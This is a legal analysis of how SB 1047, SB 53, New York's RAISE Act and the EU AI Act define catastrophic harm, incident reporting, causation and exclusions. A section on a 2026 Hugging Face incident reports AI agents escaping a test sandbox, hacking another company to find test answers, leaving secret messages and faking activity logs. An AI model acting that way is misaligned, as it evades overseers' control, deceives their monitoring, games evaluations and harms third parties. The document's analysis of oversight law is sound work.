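| | SB 1047: critical harm | RAISE Act, 2025 wording: critical harm | SB 53 and RAISE Act, 2026 wording: catastrophic risk |
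|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500m of damage, except for weapons | At least $1bn of damages to rights in money or property | More than $1bn in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Number of events | No limit | No limit | A single incident |
| Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) | Creation or use | Creation or use | Expert-level assistance in creation or release |
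| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime by the model | On any target, by the model with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by the model | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Evading control | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | None | None |

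### From "mass casualties" to more than 50 people

SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined. Emergency planners often use the phrase for any event that overwhelms local services, which in a small town could be a bus crash, but a developer might have assumed it meant thousands of deaths. New York's drafters instead set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries in 2025, and the 2026 amendment lowered it to more than 50. Cooley attributes most of the amendment's changes to a wish to align the law with California's, so New York seems to have lowered its threshold to match. California's legislators did not explain the number 50 in the findings at the start of SB 53.

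Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that kills ten people and seriously injures 41 is large enough. Property damage is a separate test and can't make up for too few casualties. An incident with exactly 50 deaths and exactly $1 billion in damage would meet neither test, because one requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and the other requires more than $1 billion in damage.

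The monetary threshold rose from $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion in the current laws, while the casualty threshold fell. SB 1047 would also have adjusted its figure for inflation every year from 2026, whereas the current laws fix theirs. At 3% annual inflation, $500 million would become about $672 million after ten years, so SB 1047's threshold would have moved slowly towards $1 billion. No agency is required to review the current figures regularly. California's yearly review covers the definitions that decide which models and companies are in scope, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

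Whether a harm qualifies depends on the kind of loss as well as the amount. The first RAISE Act counted "damages to rights in money or property", which could plausibly have included a company's lost income. Both current laws use the narrower phrase "damage to, or loss of, property", but they define property as tangible or intangible, so stolen money and destroyed data should count. SB 1047 had no monetary test for weapons. If a radiological device contaminated a port and the cleanup cost $2 billion, but no one was hurt, this would have been a critical harm only under the bill's catch-all clause, but it could qualify under SB 53 through property damage alone.

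The "single incident" requirement is probably the most restrictive change. SB 1047 expressly covered a "series of cyberattacks", and the first RAISE Act did not limit the number of events. Neither current law defines an incident. The harm from one incident can take a long time to develop, since one release of a pathogen may cause deaths for months. It is less clear whether many separate events with one cause count as a single incident. Insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center fought for years over whether the two plane strikes in 2001 were one occurrence or two, and the answer depended on each policy's wording, which gave courts more to work with than SB 53 would.

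### The routes to harm

California's legislators named three concerns in their findings: hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The three routes in the definition roughly match them.

SB 53 counts a model's help with weapons only if it is "expert-level assistance", whereas the earlier texts set no minimum level of expertise. Help of the kind found in a school chemistry book doesn't count, even if a terrorist uses it in a successful attack. SB 53 also replaced "use" with "release", which suits a gas or a virus better than a bomb. If a model helped a group steal and detonate a finished nuclear warhead, it would clearly have contributed to the weapon's use. It is debatable whether the model would have assisted in the weapon's "creation or release", though a court would probably stretch the wording to find that it had.

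SB 1047 covered cyberattacks only on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, while SB 53 covers attacks on any target, including a bank or a software company. But SB 53's cyberattack clause leaves out models that give a human hacker precise instructions, which SB 1047 covered. This omission seems to misjudge which danger is greater, because a criminal gang with an excellent AI assistant may do more damage than an AI agent acting alone.

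The standard for human oversight also changed. SB 1047 covered crimes that a model committed with "limited" human oversight, while SB 53 covers them only if there was no meaningful oversight. An operator who checks on an agent once a day provides limited oversight, but a developer could argue that a daily check is meaningful. If so, the agent's conduct would have met the oversight test in SB 1047 but would not meet the one in SB 53.

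The current California and New York laws cover far fewer crimes than SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act did, listing only murder, assault, extortion and theft. Suppose an unsupervised agent runs a chemical plant and ignores its alarms, and the resulting leak kills 80 people. If a human had done this through gross negligence, the crime would usually be manslaughter, which the earlier bills covered but the current laws don't list. They don't list arson either, so they would leave out an agent that deliberately burned down an empty $2 billion factory. But if the agent started the fire by hacking the factory's controls, it would have carried out a cyberattack, which both laws also cover. Neither law defines "cyberattack", and most of what software does to the physical world goes through other computers, so this clause could cover many of the harms that the list of crimes leaves out.

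The main addition is a model evading the control of its developer or user. A mistake alone is not evasion, however bad the result. Evasion doesn't have to involve a crime, so the 80 deaths would count if the agent at the chemical plant had also resisted its operator's attempts to shut it down.

The last clause of SB 1047's definition of critical harm covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. It would have let the law cover dangers that nobody had thought of in 2024, but developers couldn't have known in advance which dangers would count. That uncertainty would be less of a problem in SB 53, which doesn't ban any releases, than in SB 1047.

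### Hard cases

The table applies each definition to six invented events. It shows whether a foreseeable risk of each event would be of the size and kind the definition requires, leaving aside how much the model contributed. The EU column uses the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which gives no figures but requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

| Event | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, 2025 wording | SB 53 and RAISE Act, 2026 wording | EU AI Act |
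|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised agent defrauds a million people of $1,200 each | Yes | Yes | Only if this is one incident | Yes, if weaker models couldn't do it |
| A chatbot's medical advice leads to 500 deaths over three years | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| A persuasive model changes the result of an election | Doubtful | No | No | Yes |
| Trading agents cause a crash that takes $2 trillion off share prices | Doubtful | Perhaps | No | Probably |
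| A model hacks a power grid, causing $600m of physical damage and $4bn of lost business, but no deaths | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not | Yes |
| A model escapes its developer's control and harms nobody | No harm yet | No harm yet | No harm yet, but possible evidence of a risk | Possible evidence of a risk |

A thousand frauds of $5,000 each add up to $5 million, far below every American threshold. A million frauds of $1,200 each would total $1.2 billion, but they might not count as a single incident. A developer would say that each victim suffered a separate theft, and a regulator would reply that one agent carried out one scheme, possibly after one instruction. The regulator's reading seems better for a coordinated campaign, since people ordinarily call a cyberattack one incident even when it consists of thousands of automated actions. That reading is harder to defend if a thousand customers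 each tell their own copy of a model to make money and each copy independently commits fraud. Under the EU's definition, the scale of the campaign would support a finding of systemic risk, but a provider could argue that much weaker models already write convincing scams.

**Slow harm.** The chatbot's 500 deaths come from many separate conversations, so no single incident exceeds 50. They also weren't caused in a way that qualifies, since bad advice is not murder and the chatbot hasn't evaded anyone's control. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had no single-incident rule, but a prosecutor would still have had to show that a human who gave the same advice would have committed a crime involving at least gross negligence. The rigged election doesn't kill anyone or destroy property. Among the US definitions, only SB 1047's catch-all could arguably have covered it, and "public safety and security"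 doesn't naturally describe a fair vote. The EU's definition extends to public health and society as a whole, and its code of practice always treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

A market crash does not count as property damage in California, which excludes "the loss of value of equity", and the New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026) has the same rule for New York. Neither legislature explained the exclusion in the text, but the reason is probably that small falls in share prices can cause large losses. If a company worth $500 billion loses 0.2% of its market value, which can happen on any day with mildly bad news, its shareholders are $1 billion poorer. Without the exclusion, a minor hack of a large company could count as a catastrophe because of the fall in its share price alone.

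The exclusion covers the value of shares but not the shares themselves, so an agent that stole $2 billion of stock would have caused a loss of property. Bonds, currencies and houses are not equity, and a lawyer could argue that the legislature, by excluding only lost equity value, meant to count lost value in other assets. The opposing argument is that a bond whose price has fallen is neither damaged nor lost. Either way, the crash would also have to happen in one of the ways the law lists, and market manipulation isn't one of them. A crash of this size fits the EU's definition fairly easily, because that definition refers to effects on the Union market and the code of practice mentions economic security among the matters providers must consider.

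Suppose an attack cuts off a city's power and costs it $4.6 billion but kills nobody. Wrecked equipment and spoiled goods account for $600 million, which is above SB 1047's threshold but below SB 53's. Most of the cost is lost business, which doesn't clearly count as property damage, so SB 53, California's current law, probably excludes the attack. The first RAISE Act might have included it, if lost income counted as damage to "rights in money". Recital 110 of the EU AI Act mentions disruption of critical sectors, so a European provider couldn't dismiss the risk just because nobody had died.

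Catastrophic risk concerns what might happen, so a model's escape can be relevant even if it causes no harm. If the escaped model could have shut down hospitals, the developer has learned something about the risk and should take it into account in the assessments its own framework requires. Whether the developer must report the escape to the state depends on a different definition.

### Critical safety incidents

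In both states, a frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

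Some of these events are far smaller than a catastrophe. If a developer loses control of a model that operates a robot, and the robot breaks one person's wrist, the developer has to report it, because the injury doesn't have to be serious. The developer has to report the fourth kind of event even if it causes no harm.

Other events that sound much worse are not reportable. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft would not meet the first definition until somebody was hurt. If a model escaped and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone, the event would not meet the third definition, and it would fall short of the $1 billion needed for the second. Another law, such as one on data breaches, might require the developer to report either event, but the developer would have no critical safety incident to report to California's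 Office of Emergency Services.

The second kind is also ambiguous. If a terrorist releases a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but quick treatment limits the deaths to three, it isn't clear whether a catastrophic risk has "materialised". A narrow reading requires more than 50 casualties, so an effective emergency response would remove the duty to report. The better reading is that the dangerous event itself is enough to trigger the duty, but the text leaves this open.

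The earlier texts used a broader term, "safety incident". In SB 1047 it included a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, the theft or escape of weights, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. No one had to be injured, but the event had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. The first RAISE Act used nearly the same list but required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". The difference could matter when an escape does no harm. A developer in California could have argued that the escape only revealed an existing danger and didn't increase it, whereas revealing the danger would have been enough in New York.

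Under the current laws, developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, and these periods also start at different points. California's begins when the developer discovers the incident. New York's can begin as soon as the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In both states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

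### The Hugging Face incident

A real case for the definition soon arose. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment meant to have no internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models escaped the environment, and agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing content was affected. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its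 own models were responsible.

The incident was close in kind to what the drafters of SB 53 had feared, but far smaller in scale. The models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, which are two of the law's three routes to catastrophe. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the immediate consequences as limited, but points out that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

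Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His office receives the reports. He was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

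The fourth kind is less clear. A report by the research group METR, published later in August, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like deception that subverts a developer's monitoring. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests when it writes that the law expressly excludes this type of evaluation. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a *materially* increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and did little damage. The state could answer that agents able to hide an attack on one company could hide an attack on a hospital. On the facts in METR's report, which was not yet public when Snow made the statement,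 the state's argument seems at least as good.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement. The incident matched two of the bill's categories of incident, because the agents did things that no user had requested and OpenAI's technical controls failed badly. Wiener would still have needed to show that it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The bill's ban on risky releases is less relevant, because OpenAI was testing the models and had not yet released all of them.

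The EU's definition sets no minimum number of casualties, and the code of practice lists both loss of control and cyber offence as systemic risks. The AI Office could therefore question OpenAI about the breach without first establishing how much damage the agents did.

California eventually acted, but under older laws. In November, the California Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Xinhua reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, the state would have learned much more under a reporting duty with a lower threshold than OpenAI chose to tell the public. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after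 the hack* that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

### A broader definition for whistleblowers

SB 53 defines its two harm terms twice. The second set of definitions, in a chapter on whistleblowers in the state's Labor Code, replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model" throughout. This wording extends the whistleblower rules to a frontier developer's smaller models.

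Suppose a frontier developer also trains a small model on virology papers, using 10^24 operations, and a safety employee finds that it gives expert help with weapons. The developer doesn't have to cover that model in its published framework or report an injury caused by losing control of it, though the law encourages developers to report such incidents voluntarily. But if the employee reasonably believes that the model creates a catastrophic risk and a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer can't punish the employee for telling the Attorney General. This chapter doesn't give that protection to an employee of a company that has never trained a frontier model, even if the model is identical.

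The Labor Code version also adds property damage to the first kind of critical safety incident, so a theft of model weights counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property", even if no one is injured. This change affects who is protected more than what they may disclose, because the chapter protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The broader wording more clearly puts security staff who guard model weights in that group. Oddly, a theft that causes only property damage or loss counts as critical for employee protection but not for incident reporting.

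### Are the thresholds in the right place?

The casualty thresholds are arbitrary. Nothing important changes between the fiftieth casualty and the fifty-first, and New York's move from 100 to 50 suggests that legislators had no strong reason for either number. The usual defence is that any number is easier for a company to comply with than a phrase like "mass casualties". The exact number also matters less than it seems to, because nobody can forecast the toll of an engineered pathogen to within a factor of two, and one that could kill 51 people could probably kill thousands. The current laws don't use the number to decide whether a company can release a product, which makes an arbitrary threshold easier to accept.

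The Hugging Face incident strengthened the complaint that the thresholds are too high. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by models from Anthropic and Meta. The Office of Emergency Services replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is fair, since existing laws already deal with hacking, fraud and negligence, and a state office would soon start ignoring reports if it received one for every misbehaving agent.

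But this reply is a better argument for a high threshold for catastrophic risk than for a high threshold for incident reports. A company's plan for preventing catastrophes should concentrate on catastrophes. Incident reports are useful because small failures are often the only warning of large ones, which is why aviation regulators collect reports of near misses. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Three of the four reporting triggers require harm to have already happened, which is a poor design for a law meant to build evidence for later rules. California could keep the figures of 50 people and $1 billion for risk frameworks and require developers to report any serious loss of control, even if no one is hurt.

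Others object that the definition covers too few kinds of harm. It leaves out harm to elections, discrimination, gradual damage to health and most of the help a model could give human hackers. With a narrow definition, developers can test for most of the listed harms, whereas the EU's broader one leaves providers and officials to argue about whether a risk is systemic at all. That is a good reason for leaving elections to another law, but not for counting an attack on a power grid when a model carries it out and excluding it when the model writes the instructions. SB 1047 covered both kinds of attack, and its wording was no vaguer.

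In 2024 many opponents thought the whole category was speculative. Eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, and some technology executives called them "science fiction". Wiener's side responded partly with evidence from the companies themselves, and a press release on the California State Senate website cites reports by frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, of "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". After the summer of 2026 Wiener told Mission Local that the critics had been wrong.

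Wiener has a strong case on loss of control and autonomous hacking, because both have now happened outside a laboratory. The incidents are much weaker evidence about biological weapons, and none of them came close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Two of the letter's signatories, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead, so his objection is now about who makes the rules rather than whether the danger is real.

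## Probability, causation and exclusions

A threshold such as 50 casualties sets only the size of the harm. The American laws use a few general words to specify how likely the harm must be and how much the model must contribute to it, and then exclude some cases. The table draws on the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, the New York State Senate's print of the first RAISE Act and AGORA's copy of SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) matches SB 53 on every row.

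| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, 2025 wording | SB 53 and RAISE Act, 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "Unreasonable risk" | "Unreasonable risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| Link to the harm | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" |
| Harm by another person | No special rule | Counts only on three conditions | No special rule |
| Public information | Exclusion, and a smaller AI model can be the public source | No exclusion | Exclusion, but another foundation model can't be the public source |
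| Lawful federal activity | No exclusion | No exclusion | Exclusion |
| Combination with other software | Exclusion if the model added nothing material | No exclusion | Exclusion if the model added nothing material |

### How likely the harm must be

"Unreasonable risk" comes from negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they could have prevented by taking the care a sensible person would take. The blogger thezvi points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that this standard balances costs against benefits, so a developer would not have had to prove its model safe or take every possible precaution. An earlier draft of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" instead of reasonable care. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* says that even reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty, although opponents often said developers would have to guarantee safety.

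SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act refer to a "foreseeable and material risk". The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects.

Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 1,000 people. That is an average of 0.1 deaths a year. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the expected loss would be $1 million a year. Refusing to install a $200,000 filter that would remove the risk would look unreasonable. But keeping the model on the market might be reasonable if the only remedy was to withdraw it and it saved dozens of lives a year by speeding up medical research. A judge might also consider 1,000 deaths at once worse than 1,000 separate deaths, and so give the risk more weight than this calculation does.

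A risk is normally "material" if it is significant enough to affect a decision. This test doesn't require anyone to weigh what would be lost by avoiding the risk, so the medical model could pose a material risk even if releasing it was the right choice. That suits a disclosure law, because people may want to know about a risk even when it is worth taking.

"Foreseeable" usually concerns the kind of event more than its frequency. Because the statute lists biological weapons, a developer can hardly argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable, but it could argue that this particular model's ability to help with one was. The EU's wording allows a similar argument. The AI Act's general definition of risk doesn't settle the question, because it sets no minimum for probability or severity.

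None of these laws sets a probability threshold that would settle the example. A chance of 1 in 10 would surely count under all of them and a chance of 1 in a trillion under none, but 1 in 10,000 is debatable. The American definitions also don't specify a period, and a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. The definitions concern one model at a time, but if twenty models each had that yearly chance, the chance that at least one would contribute to such an epidemic in a given year would be about 1 in 500.

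A numerical limit would be clearer, but nobody can currently estimate these chances with much precision. If the law set the limit at 1 in 10,000, a company could adjust a few assumptions and report 1 in 11,000. Without a number, however, two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, but it also banned a release "if there is an unreasonable risk". Under a literal reading, a developer that tested its model thoroughly but missed a danger could have broken the ban without being negligent. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since the bill's factors for judging reasonable care applied to the whole section, including the ban. Those factors included the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful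 models.

### How much the model must contribute

Under SB 1047, both the model and the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of it had to cause or materially enable the harm. The first RAISE Act combined these requirements in one phrase and left out creation. SB 53 refers to "development, storage, use, or deployment". All three lists include storage, so they can cover an attack that uses model weights stolen from a poorly guarded server.

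None of the laws defines "materially". thezvi takes it to exclude small contributions and to require that the model make a real difference to the outcome. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which is favourable to the bill, similarly predicts that judges would look for a "but-for cause", considering whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

Suppose 40 out of 100 attempts at an attack succeed without the model and 60 succeed with it. If the model never hinders anyone, 40 of those 60 successes would have happened anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one successful attack is a third. American civil courts normally require proof that something is more likely than not, so a strict but-for test would not connect the model to the attack. If the model had raised the number of successes from 5 to 60, the chance would be about 92%, which would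 easily meet the test.

"Materially contribute" is probably a looser standard than "enable". A model that raises an attacker's chance of success by half has contributed substantially, even if nobody can show that a particular attack would have failed without it. But the two phrases may differ little, because "enable" doesn't have to mean but-for causation. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder has enabled the burglary, even if the burglar could have rented one.

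The looser wording suits SB 53, which uses the definition to guide assessments before any attack has happened. A developer can test how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model, but not whether the model will be decisive in an attack that nobody has planned yet.

### Harm by an intervening human

Most dangers on these lists, apart from autonomous crimes and loss of control, involve a person who decides to misuse the model. Opponents of SB 1047 thought that person should bear the blame. The *Floor Alert* (2024) that the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies sent to legislators objected that the bill held developers liable "regardless of the acts of intervening third parties". It compared developers to engine makers who have to guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around their engine. It also gave the example of an outsider who fine-tunes a model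 on weapons data that the original developer never used.

The comparison was unfair in one respect, because SB 1047 would not have made developers automatically liable. The state would have had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules, such as the duty to take reasonable care. The fine-tuning example was better, because the bill would have required developers to assess how later modifications could make a model dangerous. A developer could not have defended itself simply by saying that someone else had added the weapons data.

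The first RAISE Act had a clause on this point. A harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" did not count as the result of a developer's activities unless three conditions were met:

- The developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

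Suppose a group uses a chatbot to fix mistakes in making a nerve agent, then kills 120 people with the agent. The chatbot's help was probably a substantial factor in the deaths if the group could not have continued without it. If an inexpensive filter would have blocked the conversation, the deaths were also preventable.

The "probable" requirement is harder to meet. A chatbot with 50 million users will almost certainly have some who want to hurt people, but a successful nerve-gas attack by one of them is still unlikely. If "probable" had meant more likely than not, developers would almost always have escaped responsibility for misuse, and the law's references to chemical and biological weapons would have had little effect. A court could have avoided that result by reading "probable consequence" as something a sensible developer would have guarded against.

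The condition on prevention could also have favoured the models that are hardest to control. The developer of an open-weight model might argue that no design can stop a determined user from removing the safeguards, so the harm was not reasonably preventable. The state would reply that the developer could have removed dangerous material from the training data or kept the weights private. Removing the material is clearly an alternative design. It is less clear that keeping the weights private is a design, a security measure or a safety protocol, though a safety protocol could require it.

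The 2026 wording has no such clause, and neither does SB 53, so a large developer can't leave misuse out of its risk framework merely because an attacker would be making a free choice. It can still argue that the risk was unforeseeable or that its model's contribution was immaterial. In 2025 CalChamber and two technology trade associations asked California to clarify that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, but the enacted text does not include that clarification.

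### Information that is already public

California excluded harm from public information in both SB 1047 and SB 53 because a model adds little danger by repeating what people can already find. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) connects the definition of catastrophic risk to "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee explains that a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making a new pathogen.

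The two versions of the exclusion differ mainly in what counts as a public source. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get "from sources other than a covered model" or its derivatives. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A model trained below SB 1047's compute threshold was not a covered model, but it can be a foundation model under SB 53, because SB 53 defines that term without a compute threshold.

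Suppose a frontier model gives a user a twelve-step protocol for making a toxin. The facts are scattered across forty scientific papers and no website has put them together, but a smaller, free chatbot trained with 10^25 operations gives the same steps. Under SB 1047, the smaller chatbot is a public source, so any resulting harm falls outside the definition. Under SB 53, the exclusion doesn't apply, because the chatbot is a foundation model and so doesn't count as a public source, and the forty papers don't present the information in a similar form. The protocol can therefore be part of a catastrophic risk. If a website had published all twelve steps, both exclusions would apply.

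SB 1047's version of the exclusion would have weakened as AI spread, because once a small model had revealed a dangerous method, the exclusion would have covered every larger model that revealed the same one. The earlier "hazardous capability" test and the EU's definition of systemic risk have similar weaknesses.

SB 53 avoids that problem, but a developer may have to treat its model's answer as dangerous even if many free chatbots give the same answer and withholding it would protect nobody. The developer could argue that its model does not "materially contribute" to a harm that the other chatbots would have made possible anyway. But if that argument always worked, the legislature's choice not to count foundation models as public sources would have little effect.

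SB 53's wording also leaves a loophole. If someone copies the free chatbot's protocol onto a public forum, the forum is arguably "a source other than a foundation model", although a foundation model wrote the text. Under a strict reading, the original source would count, but it will often be impossible to trace.

Both exclusions cover only information that a model outputs. If an AI agent breaks into a bank using a well-known technique, its developer can't claim the exclusion by pointing to textbooks that describe the technique, because the agent carried out the attack itself. The first version of the RAISE Act had no exclusion for public information, so a developer would have had to argue that repeating textbook information did not materially enable the harm.

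### Federal activity and other software

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military lawfully used a frontier model to attack an enemy's power grid and 60 people died, neither law would treat that as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion doesn't cover foreign governments, state police or unlawful federal conduct. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a private contractor working for a federal agency. If a spy stole the model from a military server, the exclusion wouldn't cover the resulting risk, because that risk would come from the theft.

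SB 1047 had no such exclusion, but it did not apply where its requirements would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a federal contract. SB 53 has both the exclusion and a similar contract provision.

The exclusion for other software covers cases where the model plays only a minor part. For example, criminals might build a hacking program that uses a frontier model only to translate its ransom notes. The program would break into computers just as well without the model, so the harm falls outside the definition. The exclusion doesn't apply if the model finds the security flaws that the program exploits.

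In SB 1047, this exclusion depended on whether the model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause or materially enable the harm. SB 53 excludes harm if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. This adds almost nothing, because SB 53 already counts a risk as catastrophic only if the developer's handling of the model would materially contribute to the harm.

### Are these words too vague?

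Businesses complained about vagueness throughout the debate on SB 1047. In April 2024, CalChamber (2024) objected to "vague and impractical" requirements with harsh penalties, and to liability for failing to foresee how others might misuse a model. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* warned of a "huge gray zone" in which developers couldn't be sure how to comply. In its floor alert, CalChamber also questioned whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if its developer couldn't completely rule out a critical harm.

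Supporters replied that ordinary liability law already uses these words. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers must all take reasonable care, and no statute specifies exactly how much. The section-by-section summary calls "unreasonable risk" an extremely common legal standard but defines it circularly, as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. thezvi makes the better argument that the alternatives are worse for developers. The state could hold them liable for every catastrophe, however careful they had been, or officials could write a checklist of compulsory tests.

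The reply also answers CalChamber's question, because reasonable care has never required anyone to eliminate a risk. It is less convincing about predictability. Courts have decided many cases about careless driving, so drivers know roughly what the law requires. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might help with a pathogen has no comparable set of decisions to consult. Comparing the developer's protocol with other companies' protocols, as SB 1047 proposed, would have helped only if those companies were careful themselves.

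Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, also raised a constitutional objection, arguing that SB 1047's vagueness would discourage AI development and invite legal challenges. It cited Supreme Court decisions that require laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. Under the draft it was criticizing, company officers could have committed perjury, but the legislature later removed that provision. The removal mattered because courts review criminal laws more strictly for vagueness than civil and economic ones, as Rice explains in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has quoted the Supreme Court's rule that how much vagueness the Constitution tolerates depends partly on the nature of the law.

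The U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the most relevant precedent on risk. The court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and estimate its danger. The court said its ruling didn't cast doubt on other laws with terms such as "substantial risk", because those laws generally apply to what someone actually did.

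SB 1047 would have applied to an actual model and developer, so it was on the safer side of that distinction. But the court also objected that the sentencing clause left unclear how to estimate the risk and how much risk was enough. Both objections could fairly be made to a forecast of an epidemic that has never happened.

A challenge to the whole bill before anyone had enforced it would still have been difficult. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about licences for selling drug paraphernalia, the U.S. Supreme Court held that such a challenge fails unless the law is vague in all its applications. SB 1047 would plainly have applied in some cases, such as by banning the release of a model without safeguards after tests had shown that it could guide novices through making a nerve agent. The court also noted that regulations can often clarify a vague economic rule, and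 SB 1047 would have required a state agency to issue guidance every year. But laws that interfere with free speech face a stricter test, and a developer might have argued that publishing model weights is speech.

### What a wrong guess would cost

Vagueness matters most when a company can owe a large penalty for misjudging a risk, so the objection was strongest against the 2025 wording of New York's RAISE Act. Under that first version, a developer that deployed a model with an "unreasonable risk" could have owed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even if nobody got hurt. Unlike the first RAISE Act, SB 1047 limited its largest civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, though the Attorney General could have sought a court order earlier.

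SB 53's civil penalties apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. The law doesn't penalise a developer for causing a catastrophe or running an unreasonable risk. A developer can usually tell whether it has published a report or done a promised test, so vagueness in the law matters much less.

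A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so its liability for a penalty could depend on whether the risk was "foreseeable and material". A developer might decide that the 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic is immaterial and announce that its model poses no catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could call that statement misleading, but SB 53 protects statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The trade associations also criticised the phrase "specific and substantial danger" in the whistleblower rules as "inherently subjective".

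SB 53 also leaves existing liability law in place, and the legislature found that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The victims of an attack could still sue a developer for negligence. A court would decide whether the developer had acted reasonably, but without the list of factors that SB 1047 would have provided.
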